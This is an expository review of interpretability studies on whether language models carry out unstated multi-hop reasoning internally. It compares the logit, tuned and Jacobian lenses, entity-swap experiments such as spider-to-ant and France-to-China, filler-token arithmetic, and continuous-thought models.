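Some answers are easy to guess. *LLM-Based Multi-Hop Question Answering with Knowledge Graph Integration in Evolving Environments* (2024) lists relations used in MQuAKE, including country of citizenship, capital, continent, official language and head of state. A question that asks for a continent has only a handful of possible answers. A question that asks for an official language has more, but a model that always guessed English would often be right.

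The layer timings in Llama 3 also suggest that the model can reach an answer without going through most of the chain. On four-hop questions, Patchscopes first decoded the source entity at the entity's last token in layer 4.4 on average, slightly later than it decoded the answer at the end of the question. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found that a model has to process an entity in several layers, often not adjacent ones, to recall even a single fact about it. The model is therefore unlikely to complete four such lookups in succession by layer 4 or 5, so if the early answer is genuine, the model probably reached it some other way.

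Selecting only correct cases ensures that the model knows every fact in the chain, but not that it used them, so it doesn't exclude guesses. Biran and colleagues removed questions that the model could answer from a shortened version, but *Layer-Order Inversion* didn't.

The same problem may also affect the accuracy figures. Among questions for which Llama 3 could recall each individual fact, it answered 59 percent correctly on two hops, 41 percent on three and 41 percent on four. If each hop could fail separately, we would expect a fourth hop to lower accuracy again, as it did in GPT-J, whose accuracy was 44, 27 and 19 percent. The four-hop questions may be easier for Llama 3 to guess, although they differ from the three-hop questions in other ways.

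The recall-and-extract account is consistent with all of this. In that account, a shortcut is a case in which the model uses the early signal directly to choose its answer, and the paper cites work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact. But if the inversion comes mainly from shortcuts, it shows how a model can answer without multi-hop reasoning and reveals little about the order of the steps when the model does combine the facts.

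### When several bridge entities are active at once

An answer could also become readable before any single bridge entity because several candidates lead to it. Suppose a question asks for the continent where a person was born, and the hidden state weakly suggests France, Belgium and Switzerland. Each may be too weak to appear in a decoded text, but all three support "Europe". The answer would then appear first, even though the model derived it from the bridge entities.

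*Distributional reasoning in LLMs* provides evidence for such parallel candidates. It applied the logit lens to four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 6,547 questions from Compositional Celebrities. Each question asked for a fact about the country where a celebrity was born, such as its capital or telephone calling code. The researchers recorded the scores of all 117 countries that serve as bridge entities in the dataset, not just the correct one.

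They then tested whether these scores could predict the model's final scores for every possible answer:

**a** = Q**b**

Here **b** lists the scores of the countries in a middle layer, **a** lists the scores of the possible answers in the last layer, and Q is a matrix fitted separately for each type of question. For a question about the first digit of a calling code, suppose the country scores are 4 for the United States, 3 for France and 2 for Italy. The American code begins with 1, and the French and Italian codes begin with 3. If Q adds the scores for each digit, 3 gets 5 points and 1 gets 4, even though the United States has the highest score of any country.

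From about two-thirds of the way up the models, the country scores explained over half of the variation in the final answer scores on average. For calling codes in Llama 2 13B, they explained 86 percent. On average, middle-layer country scores also predicted the final answer scores better than middle-layer answer scores did. The highest-scoring countries tended to rank in the same order as their matching answers, which is harder to explain if a model only links each celebrity directly to one answer.

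The researchers repeated the test with 100 invented names, using the matrices they had fitted to real celebrities. The predictions were less accurate but still explained more than 30 percent of the variation on average, and 61 percent for calling codes in Llama 2 13B. A model can't have memorised the birthplace of someone who doesn't exist, so these results suggest it processes a guessed country much as it processes a known one.

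The researchers acknowledge that this is still a correlation. An Italian-sounding name could raise the scores of both Italy and Rome without the model deriving one from the other. The dataset also allows many shortcuts, since most of its source and target entities appear together in public training text.

A fixed order of single entities is therefore too simple a description when a model processes several candidates in parallel. But parallel candidates don't explain how an answer could be readable in layer 4, because the bridge entities as a group still came before the answers. In the paper's main example, which asks for the first letter of the colour of a banana, the letters replaced the colours only around layer 30 of Llama 2 13B's 40 layers.

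### Observations that separate the two accounts

Much of the evidence fits both accounts, partly because recall-and-extract includes the hop-by-hop route as one of several.

| Observation | Hop-by-hop account | Recall-and-extract account |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge entity comes first on two hops | Expected | The hop-by-hop route is the most likely one |
| Back-patching repairs some failures | Gives the second hop another chance | Strengthens weak recall in the low layers |
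| Written reasoning helps | Restarts the next hop from the first layer | New words make the answer easier to recall |
| The four-hop answer is readable as early as the first bridge entity | Unexpected, unless the reading is an accident or a guess | Expected |
| Replacing the bridge entity changes the answer | Expected | Expected only when the model relies on a route through the bridge entity |

The last row gives the clearest evidence that models often do use the bridge entity. Shi taught models a new first fact using a method that also moved the hidden state at the end of the description towards the new bridge entity. The models then answered 51 to 53 percent of the two-hop questions correctly. When Shi put the old bridge entity back into that hidden state, accuracy fell to between 12 and 31 percent. The heads identified in *Bridge Routing Heads* also suggest that models reach the answer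 through the bridge entity on questions that exclude the simplest shortcuts.

These experiments don't directly address the inversion claim, because they cover only two-hop questions, where the averages show no inversion. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also found the bridge entity before the answer, but in a small model trained on two-hop questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* had already objected that such training may produce an order that ordinary models don't have.

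The looped model of Massoli and colleagues does follow long chains in order, but it starts representing the next entity while it still represents the current one. In one group of chains, the researchers measured how strongly the hidden states reflected each of the two entities. The score for the current entity rose from 0.05 to 0.63 and then fell only to 0.42. Over the same period, the score for the next entity rose from 0.003 to 0.40.

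Researchers could test the inversion more directly by changing the source entity of a long question and keeping its relations. For example, if they replaced "Betty Carter" with the name of a reggae singer, the genre would lead to Jamaica instead of the United States. If the low layers at the end of the question still yielded an American president, the early answer would be a guess from the relation words. If they yielded Jamaica's head of state before Patchscopes could find reggae at any earlier word, that would be much stronger evidence against the strict hop-by-hop account.

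## Is a decoded intermediate entity used to reach the answer?

Suppose researchers decode "Texas" from a model's hidden states while it completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model may be using Texas to reach the answer "Austin", or it may associate Texas with Dallas without using that association. Anthropic's post *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares an unused representation to a scoreboard, which shows how a game is going but doesn't influence it. The post summarises experiments on Claude models that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Earlier researchers had investigated the same question with cruder edits to the hidden states.

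### Three claims about Texas

Three different claims about Texas are easy to confuse, and each needs its own test:

- Texas is *decodable* if a method such as the logit lens or Patchscopes can read it from the hidden states.
- Texas is *needed* if removing it makes the model worse at answering "Austin". Any large change can damage a model, so researchers also have to remove something unrelated for comparison.
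- Texas *determines the answer* if replacing it with another state makes the model name that state's capital.

To test the last claim, a researcher could replace Texas with California in the hidden states and leave the prompt unchanged. The model's next word would then show what the later layers did with the replacement.

| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Sacramento | The later layers looked up the capital of the new state |
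| Austin | The model used another route, or the edit missed the representation it uses |
| California | The edit only made the model more likely to say the state's name |
| Los Angeles | The edit brought in associations with California, but the model didn't look up the capital |
| An unrelated word | The edit damaged the computation |

If the model answers "Sacramento" after the edit, that is strong evidence that it uses the decoded state to find the capital, because nothing in the prompt suggests Sacramento and general damage is unlikely to produce it. An answer of "Austin" counts against use only if the edit is known to work. One way to check is to make the same edit and ask which state Dallas is in. If the model answers "California" to that question but still gives "Austin" as the capital, it probably makes little use of the Texas in its hidden states to find the capital.

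Yang and colleagues' gradient test was weaker than a swap because it measured only whether a small change made two outputs more alike.

### Supplying the bridge entity

The earliest interventions added a bridge entity instead of replacing one. In *Memory Injections* (2023), Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of". The bridge entity is the Great Barrier Reef, and the answer is Australia. The researchers turned the reef's name into a vector and added it to the output of one attention sublayer. Such injections raised the probability of the correct next word by up to 424 percent, which would take a probability from 1 percent to 5.24 percent.

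This shows that GPT-2 can answer better when a researcher injects the name, but not that it normally works out the name itself. The injected name could also make "Australia" more likely without a second hop, because the reef and the country often appear together in text.

In 2024, Li and colleagues came closer to a swap by changing hidden states along the directions that the logit lens decodes as the bridge entity, and the model's answer changed. Gurnee and colleagues describe this study as the earlier work closest to their own.

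Li's group found that copying attention outputs from the one-hop query helped most in layers 18 and 19, and they also used this finding to repair failed two-hop queries. The repair permanently changes the weights of an attention sublayer so that the two-hop query produces roughly the output that the one-hop query would have produced there.

A successful repair shows that the transferred output contains enough information to reach the answer, but it may contain more than the bridge entity. By layer 18, the model may already have retrieved part of the answer to the one-hop query about Stephen King's nationality. The same objection applies to every method that copies a whole hidden state or sublayer output.

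### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's computation into *features*, directions that each tend to become active for one recognisable concept, and traced how strongly each feature contributed to later ones. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin".

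The researchers tested this by turning off the Texas features and turning on features for other places, which they had recorded from other prompts. The model answered "Sacramento" with the California features, "Atlanta" with the Georgia features, and "Constantinople" with the Byzantine Empire features. A memorised link from Dallas could not explain "Constantinople", so the later layers must have used the inserted features.

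The same analysis also found a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model therefore seems to use both a two-hop route and a shortcut on the same question, as Yang and colleagues had warned could happen. The swaps show that the two-hop route can determine the answer, but one question isn't enough to tell how often it does.

### How the Jacobian lens works

To test many questions, Gurnee and colleagues used their *Jacobian lens* to find the direction that represents an entity in any layer. The lens finds these directions by measuring how small changes to a hidden state affect the model's later output.

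A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of a final hidden state for a tiny change in one number of an earlier hidden state. The researchers calculated this matrix for 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each and averaged the results for each layer:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(this layer, token t)

The average covers every token t and every token t′ at the same or a later position. To read a hidden state h, the lens applies this matrix and then the model's own output step:

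softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which J leaves h unchanged. In the earlier toy model, the logit lens gave "Ono" instead of "Lennon" after a quarter turn changed the state from (2, 1) to (−1, 2). If the later layers usually reverse this turn, J is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). It maps (−1, 2) to (2, 1), so the Jacobian lens gives "Lennon".

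Averaging over many texts is essential because it keeps the general link between an entity's representation and its name, while removing most of the effects specific to one query. For example, in a query about Lennon's spouse, changing the representation of Lennon affects the probability of "Ono", but in most other texts it mainly affects how likely the model is to mention Lennon.

Including later tokens also helps, because a bridge entity is rarely the next word but may well appear later. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, attributes most of the measured advantage over the logit lens to including later tokens. His review appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection commissioned by Anthropic.

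Nanda also explains why the Jacobian lens is less likely than the tuned lens to skip intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens measures the effect of a change too small to set off further computation, so it mostly decodes information that is already present.

### What the lens reads

In one two-hop prompt, the bridge entity is Mars and the answer is "red". On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens decoded "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. The logit lens also decoded "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it produced only fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward and never had "Mars" as its top word.

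The researchers compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens found the steps most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop facts. It beat both other lenses even when it used an average over only ten text sequences.

The Jacobian lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and this limit matters for two-hop questions. In LLaMA 2 7B, Biran and colleagues first decoded the bridge entity an average of 28 percent of the way through the layers. If Claude's first hop also starts that early, the lens would miss its beginning.

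Like the logit lens, it can't decode a name of several tokens, such as "John Lennon", as a unit. To get around this, the researchers built a *template lens*, which has a vector for each of about 12,700 words. For each word, they averaged the model's hidden states at the ends of short passages that lead up to it, then adjusted the average to make the word easier to distinguish from others. On a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, replacing the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping only the first tokens of the two names, "tch" and "beeth", did not change the answer.

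### Replacing a spider with an ant

In their simplest swap, Gurnee and colleagues used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". With the lens, they decoded "spider" from the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

The swap changes only the part of the hidden state that lies along the two words' vectors. Suppose that the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the hidden state is (3.6, 0.8, 2). This state contains three parts of "spider", one part of "ant" and a remainder of (0, 0, 2):

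3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (3.6, 0.8, 2)

The researcher exchanges the amounts 3 and 1 and keeps the remainder:

1 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (2.8, 2.4, 2)

"Ant" is now as strong as "spider" was. The rest of the hidden state, which might represent the request for a number of legs, stays the same, so the swap is much more selective than copying the whole state.

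The researchers repeated the swap on 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original entity. They counted a swap as successful if the model's top answer changed to the one that matched the replacement.

| Model | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |

With 50 questions, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 40 to 67 percent for Haiku and 56 to 81 percent for the other two models. The intervals overlap, so the results are weak evidence that larger models rely more on the intermediate step. But even Haiku's 54 percent is far more than general damage would produce, because the model has to give one specific new answer.

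In all three models, the swaps also worked better with directions from the Jacobian lens than with those from the logit lens or tuned lens. So if an edit along a logit lens direction failed in an older study, the direction may have been inaccurate, and the model may still have used the entity.

### Does the replacement bring its own answer?

A successful swap could still be misleading if the vector for "ant" already contains some of the vector for "6", because the edit would then insert the answer directly, without a second hop. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate entities or the answers at different depths of Sonnet 4.5. If the entity swap worked only because it contained the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But among successful trials, the entity swap took effect about 17 percent earlier, before the answer became important.

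Nanda considers a subtler version of the objection. A model might complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" with "Paris" by combining a general idea of Frenchness with a general idea of a capital city, without identifying France and then looking up its capital. Replacing "France" with "China" would still change the answer to "Beijing", because it would replace Frenchness with Chineseness.

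Another of Gurnee's experiments can't rule out this explanation. The researchers named France in the prompt, asked for its capital, language, continent or currency, and made the same swap from France to China. The model answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". Anthropic takes this as evidence that different lookups read one shared representation of the country, but a general idea of Chineseness would give the same four answers.

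The timing is better evidence. If France and Paris both relied on the same Frenchness, swapping either should have about the same effect in the layers between them. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate had a clearly larger effect there, so Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely.

A test about repeated choices is also evidence against the objection. The prompt gave Sonnet 4.5 a history of choosing A or B that ended in A, then told it whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to repeat the choice if happy and switch if sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch" at the end of the prompt, and swapping them reversed the model's choice in both directions. "Switch" has no general connection with the letter B, and switching meant choosing B only because the previous choice was A. The later layers must therefore have combined the inserted strategy with the history.

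### How much of the representation matters?

The lens finds directions that affect the model's output. A representation of China built another way might affect the answer just as much without being readable in words. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each bridge entity without using the lens. They averaged the hidden states for prompts that imply the same entity through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all entities. This procedure removes much of what is specific to one clue or one answer.

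They split each of these representations into two parts. The first was its best approximation by a combination of up to 25 Jacobian lens vectors, which accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation. The second was everything else. They then swapped each part separately in 90 two-hop questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors for the two entities' names | 60% |
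| The part built from lens vectors | 61% |
| The rest of the representation | 28% |
| The rest, while holding the readable part at its original values | 6% |

The readable part is small but produces most of the effect. Much of the 28 percent arose because later layers could rebuild the new entity in readable form and use it, even though the researchers had changed only the remaining part. When the researchers blocked this rebuilding, the swap rarely worked (last row).

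This is the strongest evidence that the model uses the decoded entity to reach the answer. Although the lens selects directions for their effect on the output, it selects the direction for "China" by its effect on saying "China" in ordinary texts. That doesn't guarantee that inserting the direction will make the model say "Beijing".

Massoli and colleagues had addressed the same worry in their looped model by exchanging states that reached one entity through different relations.

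### Readable but not used

Another experiment shows why decoding an entity is not enough to establish that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language such as Spanish, without naming the language, followed by different tasks. They could decode "Spanish" about equally often in all the tasks. They then replaced the decoded "Spanish" with "French" throughout the question.

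| Task | Result of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | Answer unchanged |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first two kinds of task followed the swap almost every time, while answers to the other two hardly changed. The changed answers show that the swap worked, so the model must have continued the passage using information about Spanish that the lens could not read.

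The same entity can also matter in different ways at different layers. The researchers gave the model descriptions such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, then asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But when asked for a different country, the model became about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. The early representation seems to help the model avoid saying "France", even though the model doesn't need it to name France. Testing only the naming question would not have revealed this role.

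### What happens without the intermediate step

Gurnee and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether the model needs the content that the lens decodes. They removed the ten most active lens directions at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next words in a normal run, so that the edit would not simply delete the answer.

Sonnet 4.5 normally answered nearly all of the 50 two-hop questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to almost zero when the intervention covered the widest range of layers. The damage was selective. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given passage were almost unaffected, and accuracy on maths problems also fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

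The ten directions may include some for the category of the answer or for what the prompt asks, so losing the intermediate entity may not explain every failure. A second experiment removed only the Jacobian lens vector for the known intermediate entity. On the two-hop questions, this changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit lens or tuned lens vector for the same entity. The comparison supports the Jacobian lens, but it doesn't measure how many correct answers the model lost.

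If removing an entity has little effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't need it, since a later layer can compensate by rebuilding what researchers removed from an earlier one. Removing directions across many layers makes rebuilding harder. Nanda adds that the lens vectors are approximate, so removing one probably leaves part of the concept behind. Pushing harder in the opposite direction would remove more of it but add more error. *Bridge Routing Heads* avoids lens directions by disabling whole attention heads, though this may also remove information other than the entity.

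### A possible route and the usual route

Replacing "spider" with "ant" shows that the model can use the intermediate entity to reach the answer, but not that it usually does. The replacement may make the model rely on a pathway that it otherwise uses only weakly.

The swap answers part of this objection. The words "the animal that spins webs" stay in the prompt, so the model can still use any memorised link from them to 8. When the answer changes to 6, the inserted entity has outweighed that link. The swap also gives "ant" only the strength that "spider" already had. But the researchers apply it at every token and in many layers, which repeatedly suppresses the original entity and may give the two-hop route more influence than it has in an ordinary run.

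The unsuccessful swaps are harder to interpret. On the roughly 30 percent of questions where Sonnet and Opus didn't follow the swap, some answers may have come from a shortcut, and the lens may represent some entities badly. In the test with France and China, which also covered months, animals and number words, failures were concentrated where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly. Swaps between countries changed 42 of 48 answers as predicted, while swaps between number words changed none of 48. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total number of predicted changes from 76 to 101 of 192, so some of the failures at normal strength came from an edit that was too weak.

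The near-zero accuracy after removal doesn't rule out memorised shortcuts. A shortcut shouldn't need an intermediate step, but removal may disrupt memorised answers too. It also lowered scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words, and some of these need only one fact. Gurnee and colleagues also filtered out shortcuts less strictly than Yang and colleagues did for SOCRATES. The swap rates therefore apply to the 50 questions Gurnee and colleagues used, not to two-hop questions in general.

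### Does the result hold in open models?

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights are public. They built the lens from 25 text sequences and had to write new test questions for the model. They reproduced the results of both reading and changing the intermediate concept, for prompts in several languages and for prompts with typing errors. Nanda considers the paper's core claims replicated.

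The result for two-hop facts was less convincing. Swapping the bridge entity made the new answer somewhat more likely, but swapping the answer itself was consistently more effective. In some of the prompts Nanda examined, the two swaps worked about equally well, as the Frenchness explanation predicts. He suspects the questions were too easy and contained too many closely related pairs, such as France and Paris. The rhyming and arithmetic experiments failed, which he says could be due to mistakes in the replication or a less capable model.

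In Shi's experiment on open models, restoring the old bridge entity sharply lowered accuracy, which supports the idea that the models use the bridge entity to reach the answer. But Shi had trained those models to represent the new entity at that position, so they may depend on it more than models without that training do. A better test on Qwen would use pairs without such a close relationship, exclude questions the model can still answer when they are shortened, and compare the two swaps layer by layer.

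## Do intermediate values surface in arithmetic and other composed tasks?

Arithmetic has unstated intermediate steps too. To complete "2 + 3 * 3 =", a model can multiply 3 by 3 to get 9, then add 2 to get 11. The 9 corresponds to the bridge entity, except that the model has to calculate it instead of recalling it. Researchers can generate thousands of such problems and know every intermediate value in advance. But there are few small numbers, so a lens can easily produce the right one by accident.

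### Does 9 appear before 11?

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) looks for intermediate values inside the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B. Each expression combines three digits from 1 to 9 with two operators, one for adding or subtracting and one for multiplying or dividing. Brackets change which step comes first, so the intermediate value is 9 in "2 + 3 * 3" but 5 in "(2 + 3) * 3". The researchers generated 8,547 expressions in which every value is a positive whole number, and kept the 4,401 that the model answered correctly.

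They applied the logit lens after each layer and checked whether the intermediate value was among the ten highest-ranked tokens, also accepting words such as "nine" and "ninth". The value appeared in 2,799 prompts (63.6 percent), in layers 16 to 27 and most often in layers 18 and 19. In all these cases, it reached the top only after an MLP sublayer, the kind of sublayer that also seems to retrieve facts.

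It is unclear how strict the test was. The method counts an intermediate value as present if it is among the top ten tokens, but the results describe the same 2,799 cases as ones where it was the top token. The main results also don't give the layers where the final answer appears, so they show that the intermediate value 9 often appears, but not that it appears before the answer, 11.

Chance could explain some of the readings. In the upper layers the model is about to output a number, so many of the top ten tokens may be small numbers. If they were ten different numbers drawn at random from 1 to 20, any given value in that range would be among them half the time, and searching every layer gives it more chances to appear. The intermediate value can also be a digit that is already in the prompt, such as the 6 in "4 + 6 / 1". Researchers could test for these effects by changing only the brackets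 and checking whether 9 appears more often than 5 for "2 + 3 * 3", and 5 more often than 9 for "(2 + 3) * 3". The main results include no such baseline.

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict a value from the numbers in a hidden state. A probe can detect values that the model doesn't store in the format of its output step. The probes predicted the intermediate value well from the first layer onward, many layers before the lens could detect it.

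A probe can do some of the arithmetic itself. If a hidden state contains the digits *a* and *b* separately, a linear formula can add them exactly and approximate their product. Across all 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, the formula 5*a* + 5*b* − 25 accounts for 88 percent of the variation. A high probe score in an early layer may therefore mean only that the digits are present, not that the model has combined them.

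Another probe classified each operator as the first or second step of the calculation and was right on every test prompt. This is puzzling because the text up to the "*" is the same in "2 * 3 + 4" and "2 * (3 + 4)", so the order of the steps can't be determined at that point unless the tokenizer joins the "*" to the bracket. The test prompts may have included only cases in which earlier text, such as an opening bracket, determined the order.

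### Two facts and a row of dots

Brauer and colleagues provide better evidence in their study of filler tokens, which are dots or counting sequences that raise accuracy on some factual questions without adding information. They used much larger models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion), and included a check for chance. Besides letter questions, they tested two kinds of arithmetic.

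In *two-fact addition*, the model has to recall the atomic numbers of two elements and add them. For tungsten and carbon, the sum is 74 + 6 = 80. Unlike the two hops from Imagine to Ono, the two lookups don't depend on each other, so the model can do both at once. With filler, accuracy rose from 21 to 24 percent in DeepSeek V3 and from 27 to 36 percent in Kimi K2.

In the *equation task*, the prompt supplies every number, but later steps depend on earlier ones. One problem sets "bec" to 50, defines "cad" as 2 × bec − 21, and asks for 2 × cad − 29. Other variables serve as distractions. Filler raised accuracy from 31 to 61 percent in DeepSeek V3 and, on an easier version of the task, from 18 to 36 percent in Kimi K2.

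The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and filler dot, and counted a value as readable when it ranked first among number tokens. With ten dots in DeepSeek V3, the first atomic number was most readable over the first few dots and the second over later ones. The sum became readable in the last layers, just before the answer position. Kimi K2 showed the same general pattern.

The answer position gets much of this information from the dots. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, 15.8 percent of its attention goes to the question without filler, but only 3 to 4 percent with filler. The dots then receive 13 to 18 percent, and they in turn attend to the question and to one another.

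### When the sum is missing

The readings also suggest where the model goes wrong. The table shows how often the two atomic numbers, or their sum, ranked in the top two number tokens after the researchers added up the readings across layers and ten dots.

| | Both atomic numbers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, correct answers | 34% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3, wrong answers | 55% | 2% |
| Kimi K2, correct answers | 72% | 11% |
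| Kimi K2, wrong answers | 82% | 1% |

Brauer and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve both facts and then fail to add them. The atomic numbers remain readable when the answer is wrong, which is good evidence for this. They appear in the top two more often in those cases, but that doesn't show better retrieval, because the sum no longer competes for one of the two places. The sum's absence is weaker evidence, because the sum is the correct answer, and a model about to give another number is unlikely to rank it highly. In 45 percent of DeepSeek V3's wrong answers, at least one atomic number is missing from the top two, so some failures may still come from retrieval.

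Retrieval seems to fail more often on questions about the letters in a capital's name. On these questions, the capital was among the top two words in 58 percent of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 48 percent of its wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the rates were 57 and 42 percent.

### Are the numbers there by chance?

To check whether the readings could be due to chance, the researchers listed the 50 highest-ranked tokens for each question across the dots and the upper half of the layers. They gave this list, without the question, to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked which numbers the first model had been thinking about. For questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots, Sonnet's top two guesses were the two atomic numbers in 82 percent of cases. With the list from a different question, the rate fell to zero. The readings are therefore specific to the question.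 The operator precedence study didn't establish this for its numbers.

The 82 percent figure overstates how often the numbers themselves are easy to read. Across all lengths and types of filler, the two atomic numbers were the top two number tokens in only 35 percent of cases. The lists also contain element names, from which Sonnet can infer the atomic numbers. When the researchers replaced both atomic numbers in the lists with random ones, Sonnet still identified the original numbers in 39 percent of cases.

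The equation task avoids this problem because its variable names are meaningless. The next table shows how often each value was among the top five number tokens in DeepSeek V3's correct answers.

| Step | Value in the example | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 50 | 22% |
| After the first multiplication | 100 | 42% |
| Value of the queried variable | 79 | 95% |
| After the second multiplication | 158 | 86% |
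| Answer | 129 | 65% |

When the researchers scored each question against another question's readings, no value scored above 2 percent. This is strong evidence that the model represents intermediate values it has calculated, including 79 and 158, which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The starting value is hard to find even though it is in the prompt. One reason may be that the researchers read only the upper half of the layers, where the model may already be computing later steps.

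The readings don't depend on the choice of lens. On two-fact addition, each value was clearest at the same layer and position with a Jacobian lens as with the logit lens, and the two lenses' accuracies differed by at most two percentage points.

The information at the dots also affects the answer, though it usually doesn't determine it. The researchers copied the information that attention reads at the filler positions from one question to another that shared one of its two elements. With 50 dots, the first question's answer rose from rank 88 to rank 18 among the possible next tokens. Copying only the 12 positions where the differing atomic number was readable produced nearly the same rise, while copying the other 41 had little effect. Even when all the positions were copied, the model gave the first question's answer in only 7 percent of cases.

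### One pass spread over many positions

A model could in principle use a row of dots like a written derivation, finishing one step at one dot and starting the next at another. To find out whether this happens, Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 on 500 equation problems under three conditions.

- Without filler, the intermediate values appear in a single pass at the answer position, the early ones in lower layers and the answer in higher ones.
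- With 25 dots, the values spread across the dots but keep the same order by layer.
- With written reasoning, each value becomes readable just before the place where the model writes it.

The layout over the dots therefore resembles an ordinary forward pass more than a written derivation. This is expected because filler adds positions but not layers, so a value that forms in layer 45 at one dot can help a later dot only in layers above 45.

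The comparison, which the researchers describe as visual, averages many examples from one task and one model. It doesn't prove that the model uses the same method with and without filler, or show whether reasoning models use dots in the same way when they could write out their steps. The researchers examined one reasoning model, Kimi K2.5, with its written reasoning switched off, and found a similar pattern on two-fact addition.

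### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some models, including those trained with Coconut or CODI, can return a result to the first layer without writing it as text. After reading the question, the model uses the hidden state from its last layer as the input at the next position, where a word's vector would normally go. It repeats this several times before answering in words. Each returned vector is called a *continuous thought*.

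Coconut's training starts with written reasoning and replaces more of it with continuous thoughts at each stage, while CODI trains one model as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its reasoning, and the student produces a fixed number of continuous thoughts instead. Training pushes the student's hidden state just before the answer towards the teacher's, so that the continuous thoughts have the same effect as the written steps.

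Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined whether CODI really carries out the steps in order. They trained a small transformer with three layers and six continuous thoughts on a task called polynomial iteration:

new state = (old state × next input + 1) mod 50

"Mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the first state is 3, the second is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and the third is 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, or 16 mod 50. The 13 is the intermediate value in this two-hop problem.

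The logit lens found the intermediate value at all six thoughts, with an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71, compared with 0.02 for a random guess. The last input wasn't readable in the thoughts. It went directly to the answer position, where the model combined it with the intermediate value.

Liang and Pan then replaced the hidden state at one position with the state from another problem that had the same last input but a different intermediate value. Replacing it at the first thought made the model give the other problem's answer in 80 percent of cases. This fell to 0.5 percent at the fifth thought and zero at the sixth, although the value was still readable at both. The later thoughts seem to hold a redundant copy of the value, since the model still answered 28 percent of the problems correctly when the answer position could draw only on the sixth thought.

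The replacement worked best, in 90 percent of cases, at the marker before the first thought. A probe could already read the intermediate value there after the second layer. The model therefore seems to complete the first hop while reading the question and to use the thoughts mainly to store the result.

### Why the earlier steps disappear

With three hops, both intermediate values were readable in most of the trained models, and the second appeared later than the first. With four or more hops, even 31, only the last one or two values were readable, although longer problems should make more use of the thoughts. Giving the model up to 20 thoughts didn't reliably reveal more steps.

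The model may not need the earlier steps. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 can give only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so states 13 and 18 both become 30, and no later step can depend on the difference between them. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information in this way. The probability that four inputs in a row preserve everything is (20/49)⁴, or about 3 percent. A model can therefore often predict the answer from the last few inputs and a rough summary of the rest.

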